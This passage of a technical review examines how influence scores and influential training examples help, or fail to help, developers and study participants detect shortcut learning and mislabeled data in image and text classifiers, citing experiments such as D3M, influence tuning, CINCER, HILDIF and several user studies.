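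Finding several such exceptions could show a developer what the model has learned. But *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* reports that the ranking often fails to find them in real networks. The researchers tested the ranking on colored digits, artificially corrupted photographs, faces whose age correlated with gender, and birds whose species correlated with the background. When they took as many top-ranked images as there were exceptions in the data, usually less than 25% of those images were exceptions.

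One explanation of how exceptions to a shortcut differ from mislabeled examples uses a seagull photographed in a desert. The background conflicts with the usual sea, but the bird still looks like a seagull, and a fully trained network makes some use of that. If a seagull is labeled as a dog, nothing in the image supports the label. The desert photo therefore stands out less as the network learns more about the real task.

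Their remedy is to calculate self-influence after only five passes through the data, using a loss function that favors examples that are easy to learn. This makes the network rely more heavily on the shortcut. This method raised the share of exceptions among the top-ranked images, and keeping only images that ranked in the top 100 of their class in three separate runs improved precision by a further 16% on average. In the face dataset, where most young people were women and most old people were men, the highest-ranked images included boys and very elderly women. Someone looking at these might well guess that the model was using gender.

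The method depends on the network learning the shortcut before the real task. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut is easier to learn when it correlates more strongly with the label, which supports this assumption. But in its experiments on bird images, the network learned one shortcut faster than the correct labels and another more slowly, so an early checkpoint could miss the slower one. The search also has nothing to find if the data contain no exceptions, as in the bird and dog experiment.

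### Choosing a prediction to explain

A tagged X-ray of an adult that the model misclassifies as a child's is a better starting point than a tagged X-ray of a young child. The model probably classifies the child's X-ray correctly and with confidence, which makes all the influence scores small. The error on the adult's X-ray also suggests a shortcut.

Training examples can also reveal a shortcut that is absent from the test image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of training images that contained sheep. The network came to rely on the square and often classified sheep without it as cows. For one such mistake, a heat map of the test image highlighted the sheep, since there was no square to highlight, but the training images with the highest gradient cosine showed sheep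 with red squares.

An image that lacks the shortcut can therefore reveal it, if the shortcut's absence causes the mistake. However, as in the experiment with birds and dogs, the square identified the class, so a list of ordinary sheep images would also have been full of red squares. Bacha and George get stronger evidence by locating the important part of each training image.

### Which shared feature mattered?

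Influential photographs of sheep may share grass, wool and a red square, and a ranking alone doesn't show which of these affected the prediction. Bacha and George address this by calculating how a slight change to each pixel of a training image would change the gradient cosine between that image and the test image. They display the result as a heat map on the training image. The calculation uses the same idea as Koh and Liang's for the "child" feature, but without the inverse Hessian.

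The map highlighted the red square more than the sheep. When Bacha and George added the square to a larger share of the sheep images, accuracy on sheep images without it fell, and the maps highlighted the square more strongly. This is better evidence than the ranking because the square's importance in the maps rose with the network's reliance on it.

They also tested whether highlighted pixels mattered when no shortcut was present. For each of 50 CIFAR-10 test images, they chose the 20 most helpful images from a set that the network had not trained on. They kept only the top 20% of each image's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset average, and trained on the result for one step. The test loss fell by an average of 0.078. When they kept a random 20% instead, it rose by 0.083. The advantage was statistically significant when they kept up to 60% of the pixels, but not at 70%. The experiment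 covers a single training step, so the highlighted pixels may matter less over a full training run.

A red square is also easy to see in a heat map. But word overlap is a relationship between two sentences, which highlighting individual words can't show clearly. For this reason, Han and colleagues argue for using influential examples in language inference, where a reader can compare whole sentence pairs.

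A feature may also correlate with the label without affecting the model. *UNMASK* (2026) therefore separates the search for correlated features in text from a causal test of whether the classifier relies on them. Adding the hospital tag to X-rays of adults is one such test, and it can show clearly whether the model relies on the tag even if the influence scores that suggested the test were poor.

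### Starting from a group of failures

Influence lists for single predictions are noisy, but a shortcut should affect many predictions in a similar way. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, use this by averaging TRAK scores over groups of validation examples, such as old women in a dataset where most old people are men. The combined score of training example *i* is

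Aᵢ = Σ (weight of group g) × (average score of i for group g)

where each group's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its average loss. With two groups whose losses are 2.0 and 0.5, the weights are about 0.82 and 0.18. A negative total means that the example hurts the groups on which the model does badly. D3M removes all such examples and retrains.

The table shows accuracy on the group the model handled worst. D3M needs group labels only for a validation set, and Auto-D3M needs none. GroupDRO, an established method that changes the training objective, needs group labels for both the training and validation data.

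| Task | Ordinary training | Auto-D3M | D3M | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from faces | 56.7% | 76.0% | 75.6% | 74.8% |
| Blond hair from faces | 45.9% | 83.8% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| Waterbirds and land birds | 57.9% | 81.0% | 87.2% | 72.5% |
| Language inference | 67.2% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 77.7% |

Auto-D3M looks for validation examples that depend on different training data from the rest of their class. For each class, it arranges the examples' lists of influence scores in a matrix, finds the direction in which the lists vary most (the first principal component), and treats the examples at one end as a possible failing group. In these experiments, that group contained 35% of each class.

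These gains are strong evidence that attribution can find the data behind a shortcut, because Jain and colleagues retrained the models and measured the result. On the age task, D3M also removed fewer than half as many examples as balancing the groups would have required. The method can repair a model even if nobody knows what the shortcut was, although the removed examples often formed recognizable groups. On ImageNet, Jain and colleagues used it to find biases involving color, and others involving objects that often appear together. Most of the computation goes into the scores, which they typically averaged over 100 models, each trained on half the data.

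### Training a model to ignore a known shortcut

If developers already know the shortcut, they can use influence scores to train the model away from it. Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, start with the idea that the shortcut should not determine which training examples influence a prediction. They pick an example and compare it with two small sets of training examples that have the same label. One set also has the same value of the confounding feature, and the other has a different value. The additional loss is

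(average influence of the first set − average influence of the second set)²

The method measures influence by the cosine similarity between gradients and alternates between reducing the influence-based loss and training on the task as usual. Because the influence score is computed from gradients, reducing this loss requires second derivatives. Embedding tuning, a variant that needs less compute, compares only the features that enter the last layer.

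In one experiment, Han and Tsvetkov trained a BERT model to separate short sentences from long ones. They put the word "Negative" before 90% of the short training sentences and "Positive" before 90% of the long ones, and swapped the words for the rest. In the test data, the words matched the length only half the time. After ordinary training, the average difference in influence between the two sets was 0.093. Influence tuning reduced it to 0.035, compared with 0.019 for a model trained without the added words.

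The second task was to identify whether a sentence's main verb ended in "-ing". In 99.7% of the training sentences, the order of "the" and "a" gave the same answer. The table shows accuracy on test data where the shortcuts were less reliable, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Sentence length | Verb form |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
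| Embedding tuning | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary, without the shortcut | 85.0% | – |

The adversarial method penalizes a model for retaining information about the confounding feature. Both of Han and Tsvetkov's methods outperformed it, though neither matched the accuracy of the sentence-length model trained without the shortcut. Both also require the confounding feature's value for at least some examples. Influence tuning still reached 78.2% on sentence length and 81.7% on verb form when only 5% of the training data had those values. These averages exclude runs that failed to learn the training data, up to two of the five.

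Correcting a model is riskier when nobody has identified the shortcut. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compared methods for this situation on UrbanCars, an image benchmark with built-in shortcuts. Most of the methods had lower accuracy on the worst group than a simple classifier trained on the same image features with no correction.

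## Whether people notice a shortcut when shown influential examples

Influential examples reveal a shortcut only if the viewer spots the feature they share and recognizes that it shouldn't affect the prediction. Few controlled experiments have tested whether people do this. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) found that influential examples made people more cautious about recommending a model, but no better at telling a normal model from a faulty one. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reported better results when the important words inside the examples were highlighted, although only nine people took part.

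### Models with a planted tag, stripe or blur

Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who has to check a network that grades knee arthritis from X-rays, without knowing that the network relies on a hospital tag. To recreate this situation, they planted three kinds of shortcut: a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a slight blur of the background. The tag and stripes are easy to see, but the researchers categorize the blur as non-visible. Each shortcut marked a single class. The images were hand X-rays in five age groups, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

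The researchers then added each shortcut to images of other classes. They classed a model as faulty if more than 85% of its predictions switched. In the normal models, fewer than 10% switched for any of the three shortcuts. Many demonstrations of explanation methods lack this check, so nobody can be sure what the model relied on.

The influence scores came from simplified copies of the networks. For each network, Adebayo and colleagues compressed its internal features to 1,000 numbers per image and trained a logistic regression on them to reproduce its outputs. The copies' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the originals'. Using copies avoids most of the problems that influence functions have in deep networks, but the scores could miss whatever the copies did not reproduce. For 150 test images, the influence rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with representer points and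 0.76 with TracIn, so those methods would probably have produced broadly similar lists of influential examples.

### Three ways to compare a normal and a faulty model

Before involving participants, Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations themselves. They used three measures, each for a different situation a developer might face.

| Measure | Explanations compared | What a high similarity means |
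|---|---|---|
| Known signal | A faulty model's explanation of an image with the shortcut, and an ideal explanation that points only to the shortcut | The method can confirm a shortcut that the developer already suspects |
| Cause for concern | A faulty and a normal model's explanations of images without the shortcut | A developer who doesn't know about the shortcut gets no warning |
| False alarm | A faulty and a normal model's explanations of images with the shortcut | The method may make a normal model look faulty |

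For heat maps, the measures score how closely two images resemble each other. Unrelated images score close to 0, and anything above 0.75 is a strong resemblance. SmoothGrad, a method that averages heat maps over noisy copies of an image, scored 0.66 on the known-signal measure for the tag in hand X-rays but 0.20 for the blur. It could therefore help confirm a suspected tag, but not a suspected blur. Its false-alarm score for the tag was 0.55, a moderate resemblance, so SmoothGrad might highlight the tag even when the model ignores it.

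The cause-for-concern score for the tag was 0.39, a weak resemblance on the same scale, so the two models' heat maps did differ on images without a tag. But a developer would need a normal model to make the comparison, and a developer who had one would probably use it instead.

There is no ideal picture to compare a list of training examples with, so Adebayo and colleagues measured class agreement. This is the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's true class, as in the identical class test of Hanawa and colleagues. Adebayo and colleagues tested statistically whether the distribution of class agreement differed between models. They found a difference on the known-signal measure but none on the other two. Class agreement therefore did not reveal the model's fault on images without the shortcut.

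### When a better score means a worse model

When the test image had the shortcut, whether the tag, the stripes or the blur, the faulty models' lists contained a larger share of training images with the same shortcut, as a developer would hope. But class agreement also rose, because every training image with the shortcut belonged to the same class.

Suppose the explanation for a model's prediction on a young child's tagged X-ray consists of ten training images. For a normal model, seven show young children and three show slightly older ones. For a faulty model, all ten are tagged X-rays of young children. Class agreement is 70% for the normal model and 100% for the faulty one, so a developer who judges explanations by that number would prefer the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues warn that the metric can give "illusory confidence" in such a model. A person who looks through the images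 and thinks "these are all young children, as they should be" would make the same mistake.

They advise that developers who use influential examples should explain a test image that contains the suspected shortcut, which means the developers must already suspect one. The red squares that Bacha and George planted were found without any prior suspicion, but Bacha and George did not test whether other people would notice them.

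### Rating a dog-breed model for deployment

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people to judge models that classify dog breeds. The participants included 30 machine learning researchers, 21 practitioners and 50 others who knew the field well. Another 47 had limited familiarity with it and 52 had none. The team assigned the participants at random to two groups and told only one group that the models might rely on shortcuts.

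Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons. Some saw SmoothGrad heat maps, and others saw influential training examples. A third group saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a model's prediction of a class depends on a concept, such as floppy ears, defined by a set of example images. In the control condition, participants saw only the model's predictions.

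The table gives the median ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between an explanation and the control condition in the researchers' tests.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential examples | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
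| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among people who had not been told about shortcuts, influential examples lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and the normal model's by the same amount. The examples made people more cautious about both models, which a general warning about AI might also have done. These medians would not have helped a company choose between the two.

Telling people about possible shortcuts did not help those who saw influential examples. They still gave both models a 3, and the difference from the control group's 4 for the faulty model was not statistically significant. The only group that rejected the faulty model had been told about shortcuts and shown TCAV results. TCAV can reveal a shortcut only if somebody has already defined it as a concept, so this success also depended on knowing what to look for.

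Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who didn't know about the shortcut, because a median of 3 is a neutral rating, not a rejection. But even among these people, heat maps and TCAV each produced a one-point gap between the two models' ratings, while influential examples produced none. The reported tests compared explanations with one another and with the control condition, so they don't establish whether these gaps were larger than expected by chance.

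### How much the ratings can tell us

Two sets of ratings on a five-point scale can have the same median but very different averages. Ratings of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5 have the same median as 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, but their averages are 3.6 and 2.4. Influential examples could therefore have helped some participants without changing the median. Small gaps in ratings may also mean little. In the control condition, people who had been told about shortcuts but saw only predictions, without explanations, preferred the faulty model, 4 to 3.

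The study tested only one task, and a medical task could be easier or harder. Most people know that a tag or a stripe has nothing to do with a dog's breed, but someone without medical training might not know which marks on an X-ray matter. A radiologist would know, and might also be more suspicious. The medians combine ratings from researchers and from people who had never worked with machine learning, so they could understate what an experienced developer would notice.

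The biggest weakness is probably asking people whether they would recommend the model, since someone can notice a shortcut and still recommend it, perhaps because its predictions look accurate. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

Deployment ratings can still reflect a shortcut that people find obvious. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked a similar question about dog-breed models, using three types of heat map and a shortcut in the background of the photographs. Although some participants still recommended the faulty model, its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the normal model. Two of the three heat maps produced a two-point gap, so the scale itself can't fully explain why influential examples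 produced no gap in 2022.

Sixt and colleagues asked people about the shortcut directly. They generated pictures of two kinds of cartoon animal that differ in leg position, and trained a network that also relied on color and, to a lesser extent, shape. They then asked 240 people whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network's decisions. One group saw only a grid of images sorted by the network's output. Another saw counterfactuals (images altered step by step until the prediction changes), and a third saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network.

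After unusable responses were excluded, 192 participants remained. People shown the plain grid answered 80.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 84.5% for those shown counterfactuals, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those shown concepts got about 32% right, well below the 50% expected from guessing. For the color shortcut alone, people shown counterfactuals did better than those shown the grid, 82.3% to 59.2%.

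None of these explanations used influence scores, but the experiment suggests a tougher baseline for influential examples. They should reveal more than a developer could learn by sorting a few dozen images by the model's output and looking at them. Sixt and colleagues also found that many participants expected a relevant feature to apply without exception. These participants saw blue animals of both kinds, concluded that color didn't matter, and mostly missed the shortcut. Someone who reasons this way might dismiss a hospital tag as irrelevant because two of the ten most influential X-rays lack it.

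### Highlighting the words inside influential examples

An influential training example may be several paragraphs long, so it helps to know which part of it mattered. Pezeshkpour and colleagues calculated how the influence score would change if each word's embedding changed slightly, then highlighted the words with the largest effect, as Bacha and George later did for pixels. They computed the influence scores with RelatIF, restricted to the last layer of a BERT model. As an alternative to influence scores, they ranked training examples by how similar their features were to those of the test example.

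When a shortcut is a single word, a program can replace much of the manual reading. It takes the 10% of training examples with the highest scores and the 10% with the lowest, finds the most important word in each example, and lists the words that come up most often. For a pattern such as word overlap between two sentences, a person still has to look at the highlighted examples.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues first tried to recover a known shortcut in film reviews. Some reviews include a rating such as "8/10", so a model can classify them without understanding the text. The researchers trained a model on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that contained a rating. Reversing the ratings, such as turning a 9 into a 1, flipped 34% of the predictions, so the model was using the ratings. The table shows how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the five words each method ranked as most important.

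| Method | Test reviews for which it found a rating |
|---|---|
| Random words | 1.7% |
| RelatIF without highlighting | 0% |
| Highlighting in the test review, best version | 78% |
| RelatIF with gradient highlighting | 98% |
| Feature similarity with gradient highlighting | 84% |

RelatIF alone scored zero, but a person reading the influential reviews it found might still notice the ratings. To get a list of words from those reviews, the researchers treated every word as equally important, so common words could keep a rating off the list. The results varied a lot between combinations of methods. Replacing simple gradients with integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, lowered the success rate from 98% to 78% when combined with RelatIF and from 84% to 53% when combined with feature similarity.

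The word-overlap shortcut in language inference was harder to find. The test used 1,000 sentence pairs from HANS, and a method succeeded if the most important word in a training pair appeared in both of its sentences. RelatIF with gradient highlighting succeeded 37.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random words. Feature similarity, which is not an influence score, reached 80.9% with integrated gradients.

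Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that nobody had reported, which is closer to a developer's real situation. In a dataset of offensive tweets, they read through the influential examples and saw nothing unusual. When they added highlighting, the most commonly highlighted words and symbols included "@", "!", "you", "is" and "white". Hiding "white" flipped 33.3% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, and hiding "!" flipped 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word.

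Influential examples alone were enough for researchers to notice a shortcut in a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. They saw that a test question of the form "Is X the same as Y?" often had influential training questions of the same form. Rewording such questions as "Is X different from Y?" should have reversed every answer, but only 23% of the predictions changed. The pattern was probably easier to spot because it was in a short question rather than a long text. The researchers also knew the models well and were searching for shortcuts.

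### Nine graduate students and three planted shortcuts

To see whether other people could do the same, Pezeshkpour and colleagues recruited nine graduate students who worked on language processing and machine learning. They planted three shortcuts in film reviews. For the first, they inserted six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" and "mysterious", into positive training reviews. For the second, they replaced the names in positive reviews with six common first names. For the third, they left male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones. In the test reviews, the planted words no longer indicated the right answer.

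Each student completed three tasks, each with a different shortcut and a different explanation method. In each task, the student saw explanations for ten reviews that the model had misclassified, then named the words most likely to be the shortcut and the label those words went with. Students could also type their own text to see what the model predicted.

| Explanation | Planted words identified | Texts tried on the model | Minutes spent |
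|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples (RelatIF) | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential examples with highlighting | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Influential examples were almost useless without highlighting, and the students mostly gave up early. With highlighting, they found nearly half of the planted words. They also tried more than four times as many texts on the model, probably because the highlighted words gave them something specific to test.

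The difference between 3.7% and 47.0% is large, but each method was used only nine times, and the study reports no statistical tests for this comparison. The gap between 31.6% and 47.0% is much less certain. The conditions also favored highlighting, because the students knew there was a shortcut consisting of specific words, and the reviews were long enough to be tedious to read. A tag in a photograph takes far less time to find, so influential examples without highlighting may be at less of a disadvantage with images.

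The study didn't include a normal model either, so it can't show how often people would find shortcuts that aren't there. If "mysterious" is highlighted in several positive reviews, it could be a planted word or just a word people use about films they like. Students who could query the model had a way to check, but the results don't show how well that would keep people from wrongly suspecting a normal model.

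Highlighting may also make a wrong prediction more convincing. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* tested this with images, using nearest neighbors rather than influence scores.

In the 2023 experiment, 163 people saw 24 misclassified images, each with a similar training image. Boxes marked the important regions for half of them. For one set of ambiguous images, people rated the classification as more correct with the boxes (3.04) than without them (2.83). The difference is small, but highlighting would have to lower these ratings to help people notice mistakes.

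### Similar cases and a discriminatory model

Training examples can also reassure people who ought to be worried. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, using a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. The model predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time.

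The study had 83 participants in three conditions. The 28 people in the baseline condition saw a candidate's profile, the prediction, and some information about where the model came from. Another 27 also saw accuracy statistics. The last 28 saw all of this plus histograms of the candidate's scores and short profiles of the three most similar candidates in the training data. Everyone judged whether each of eight candidates would pass, then answered questions about the model.

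Nobody in any condition worked out the model's rule. In the baseline condition, 12 of the 28 participants mentioned possible unfairness related to race or gender, and fewer did so in each of the other two conditions. People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other conditions. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the baseline condition.

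The profiles of similar candidates were accurate but misleading. They showed each candidate's real exam result instead of the model's prediction, so a Black man who had passed was listed as passing even though the model would have failed him. Influential examples can mislead in the same way because they normally come with their recorded labels.

This experiment can't show how much the similar cases contributed, because the condition that included them also added the histograms. Accuracy statistics alone raised the average rating for racial fairness from 3.9 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, and it stayed at 4.8 when the histograms and profiles were added. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between conditions. Correll and colleagues also chose the similar candidates by the distance between their features, not by influence, and designed the display to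 mislead. The result suggests caution about adding training cases to a crowded dashboard, but it doesn't show that influential examples would have hidden the discrimination.

### How few experiments test influence scores

The studies by Adebayo et al. and Pezeshkpour et al. appear to be the only controlled experiments that planted a shortcut and gave people influential examples to help them find it. Other experiments with influential examples mostly measured trust. *Effects of influence on user trust in predictive decision making* (2019) presented training examples as facts that users could check, to increase their trust. Zhou, Hu et al. studied the same idea in *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, with training examples that varied in influence. More trust is good only if the model is trustworthy, and someone looking for a shortcut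 may need to trust the model less.

Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, show how easily the choice of examples can change trust. Their method looks for a set of training examples that are influential but also different from one another, by maximizing

total influence of the set + γ × diversity of the set

where γ controls how much diversity counts. They showed 20 people with computer science experience ten training images of clothing chosen this way and ten chosen by influence alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average trust rating was 4.1 for the diverse set and 2.6 for the other. One participant explained that more variety made it more trustworthy. But a varied set of examples is no evidence that the model ignores shortcuts.

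In another test, Bhatt and colleagues asked 20 new participants to draw the line that a simple model used to separate two classes of points. They scored how closely each drawing matched the direction of the real line, with 1 meaning the same direction. Participants averaged 0.99 after seeing ten diverse influential points, 0.39 after seeing the ten most influential points, and 0.33 after seeing ten random points. The most influential points were often close together, so they revealed little about the rest of the model. The test measured understanding rather than trust, though only on a two-dimensional problem with a straight boundary.

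Larger experiments have tested similar training examples chosen without influence scores, and the results give some reason for concern. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) ran two experiments with a total of 349 people. In both, people who saw similar examples alongside a classifier's mistakes judged those mistakes to be more correct. A similar example can make an error look understandable, which may be useful, but not if people conclude that the model was right.

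In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained one model to predict reoffending from racially biased data and another from data processed to reduce the bias, then asked more than 160 people to judge the fairness of the predictions. Each person saw one of four types of explanation, including one based on similar training cases. They found that different types may be better at exposing different problems, such as a bias throughout the model or unfair treatment in a particular case. Nobody appears to have run a similar comparison with influence scores and asked people directly which feature the model was relying on.

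## How reviewers and developers use training examples to correct data

Some tools retrain the model after a person corrects an influential example's label or rates its relevance. CINCER is meant to find wrong labels, and HILDIF is meant to weaken shortcuts in language models. HILDIF was tested with one real person, and CINCER apparently with simulated answers. Interviews and a survey also suggest that attribution methods give developers only part of what they want.

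### Checking a new label against an old one

Some datasets keep growing after the first model is trained, for example when app users label their own activities. A program can compare each new label with the model's prediction and ask a person about any that differ. But a wrong label that gets past this check stays in the training data and makes the model more likely to accept similar errors. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Bontempelli and colleagues, 2021) introduces CINCER, which is designed to check the old labels as well.

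For each new example, CINCER subtracts the probability of the recorded label from the probability of the model's predicted class. If the difference exceeds a threshold, which was 0.2 in the experiments, CINCER treats the example as suspicious. Suppose a new image is labeled 4, but the model gives 9 a probability of 85% and 4 a probability of 10%. The difference is 0.75, so CINCER finds a training image labeled 9 that conflicts with the new label and shows the reviewer both images. The new label is probably wrong if the old image really is a 9, but if the old image is a mislabeled 4, the reviewer can correct that label instead. The model then retrains on the corrected data.

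The best training example to show is the one whose removal would most increase the probability of the new label. Influence functions estimate changes in loss, but the two rankings are the same. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the new label, so for small changes

change in p ≈ −p × change in loss

Since *p* is the same for every candidate, CINCER can pick the strongest opponent of the new label. It searches only training examples labeled with the predicted class, so that the reviewer can see why the two examples conflict. The chosen example may still look different from the new one, because outliers often have high influence. Teso and colleagues suggest searching only among examples that look similar to the new one.

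### Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix

Teso and colleagues found that ordinary influence functions gave unstable rankings. Their networks stopped training early, so the Hessian could have negative curvature, and the wrong labels distorted it further. Weight decay and additional training did not solve the problem. They therefore replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix,

F = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_y P(y | xᵢ) g(xᵢ, y) g(xᵢ, y)ᵀ

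where P(y | xᵢ) is the probability the model gives to class *y* for training input *i*, and g(xᵢ, y) is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability. For a classifier with the usual loss, F is the same as the Gauss-Newton matrix, so it has no negative curvature. The recorded labels don't appear in the formula, so a wrong label can affect F only through the parameters the model learned from it.

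To save computation, CINCER uses only the part of F for the last layer. Tests counted how many of the five or ten highest-scoring old examples were mislabeled. The full matrix did best, the last-layer version came a close second, and both generally did better than Koh and Liang's stochastic estimation.

### What correcting both labels achieved

Teso and colleagues tested CINCER on images, newsgroup posts, income records and breast cancer data, with random errors in 20% of the training labels. The models started with 100 labeled examples, or 500 for the newsgroup posts, then received more one at a time. CINCER corrected 33% to 80% more labels than two alternatives. Both alternatives had the reviewer check only the new example, but one also deleted the conflicting old example if the reviewer confirmed the new label. CINCER found about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the other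 methods, and its models made better predictions. Both labels were correct in only about 5% of the pairs it flagged for review.

The comparison favors CINCER because all the methods asked a similar number of questions, but each CINCER question requires the reviewer to check two labels instead of one. CINCER therefore used about twice as many checks to correct at most 80% more errors. The alternatives might have corrected as many errors if the reviewer had used the extra checks on the old examples with the highest self-influence.

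A version that showed the most similar old example is a fairer comparison because it also asked about two labels. Its models always made worse predictions than CINCER's. On the income records, the two versions corrected the same number of labels and CINCER's models still made better predictions, which suggests that influence scores helped select errors that affected the model more.

The paper describes no human reviewer, and the corrections apparently came from the original, correct labels. The experiment therefore tests whether CINCER selects the right examples to check, but not whether seeing two conflicting examples helps a person decide. Seeing them could even do harm, because Ford and colleagues found that people judged a classifier's mistakes to be more correct when they saw similar training examples. A clear 9 might persuade a reviewer to relabel a badly written 4 as a 9.

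CINCER should at least work despite some reviewer mistakes, because so many of its questions involve a wrong label. If a reviewer checks 100 pairs, each with one wrong label and one correct one, and misjudges 5% of the labels, they would fix 95 errors and introduce 5. A reviewer who misjudges 17% would fix 83 and introduce 17. Both would improve the data, unless the examples they saw led them to make many more mistakes than usual.

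### One expert's ratings of influential sentence pairs

In *HILDIF*, Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) ask a person about similarity instead of labels. They tested this method on the word-overlap shortcut in language inference, using a BERT model trained on MultiNLI. They evaluated it on HANS, whose sentence pairs are designed to expose this shortcut and two related ones. For almost every pair, the original model predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, whether or not it did.

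The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer picks five sentence pairs from the validation data, either at random or because they contain a suspected shortcut.
2. For each pair, an approximate influence function finds the 10 or 20 training examples that would most reduce the loss if they had more weight.
3. A person rates how similar each training example is to the chosen pair, from 1 ("very different") to 5 ("very similar"). Two examples count as similar if they contain the same kind of shortcut.
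4. The program creates ten variations of the training example for each point of its rating, by replacing words with synonyms or translating the sentences into another language and back. It then trains the model further on these variations.

A training example rated 4 therefore produces 40 variations, and even one rated "very different" produces ten. Zylberajch and colleagues had the resources for only one human rater, an expert. In the versions without a rater, every training example received a 5.

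The table shows accuracy on HANS pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first. The second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first in "subsequence" pairs and a complete grammatical part of the first in "constituent" pairs. The results are averages over three models, with 20 training examples for each of the five chosen pairs.

| Version | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
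|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.0% | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| Random pairs, no ratings | 2.4% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| Random pairs, expert ratings | 2.1% | 4.2% | 19.2% |
| Handpicked pairs, no ratings | 3.8% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| Handpicked pairs, expert ratings | 20.8% | 18.8% | 41.6% |

The ratings helped considerably when the developer had handpicked the pairs, but hardly at all when the pairs were random. Zylberajch and colleagues explain that most training examples for random pairs were hard to compare because they contained several shortcuts or none. With handpicked pairs, most training examples contained the same shortcut, so the expert could easily spot the exceptions. The method therefore works best for a developer who already suspects a particular shortcut.

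Even the best version was only about 61% accurate across all HANS pairs, including those where the second sentence does follow, compared with 51% for the original model and 50% for guessing. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed close to its original level.

Ratings below 5 also reduce the number of variations, so the versions with and without ratings trained on different amounts of new data. This probably doesn't explain the gain, since the ratings made little difference for random pairs, but a version with shuffled ratings would have been a better control. Only one expert gave ratings, so the experiment didn't test whether other people would give similar ones.

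### What practitioners said they wanted

Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed six developers and four users of machine learning systems for *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*. The researchers recruited the participants through their own contacts, and none of the ten was familiar with training data attribution.

The developers mostly used standard models and spent much of their time on the data. When asked which training examples might be important, they mentioned wrong labels, examples unlike the rest of the data, and examples close to or far from the boundary between classes. They also described problems that few tests of attribution methods cover, such as missing entries, outdated records and dates that a program had read as ordinary numbers. One developer doubted that a single example from a large dataset would be informative and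 wanted to see relevant data at the level of a whole collection.

The users who worked with chatbots wanted training examples that would help them ask better questions. A doctor was interested in similar cases as a way to judge how far to trust a prediction, but had little time to look at them and called back-and-forth interaction with the system "absolutely unrealistic".

The 2024 study by Nguyen and colleagues uses the same ten interviews, so its interview findings are not independent evidence, but it adds a survey of 31 developers. The developers were asked to imagine debugging two models, one that identified birds in photographs and one that scored credit applications. For each model, they saw a real misclassification and adjusted a display of training examples until it gave them the most useful information about the error. They could rank the examples by the effect of removing them,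 changing their labels or giving them ten times as much weight. They also chose how to measure the effect and how many examples to see, up to ten.

| Choice | Bird photographs | Credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the example | 33% | 42% |
| Change its label | 30% | 16% |
| Give it ten times the weight | 37% | 42% |
| Measure the loss | 60% | 35% |
| Measure the probability of the predicted class | 10% | 42% |
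| Measure the probability of the true class | 30% | 23% |
| See ten examples | 67% | 61% |

In the survey, developers' only statistically significant preference was for seeing ten examples, and nobody chose to see just one or two. Ten was the most they could choose, so the survey can't show whether they would have wanted 20 or 50, although some said a group should be small enough to manage.

The preferred action depended on what the developer thought had caused the error. Developers who thought the training images of a bird were too similar often wanted to collect more varied ones. Some participants instead tried every setting and submitted the one that improved the model most, so their choices may reflect that particular error more than their general preferences.

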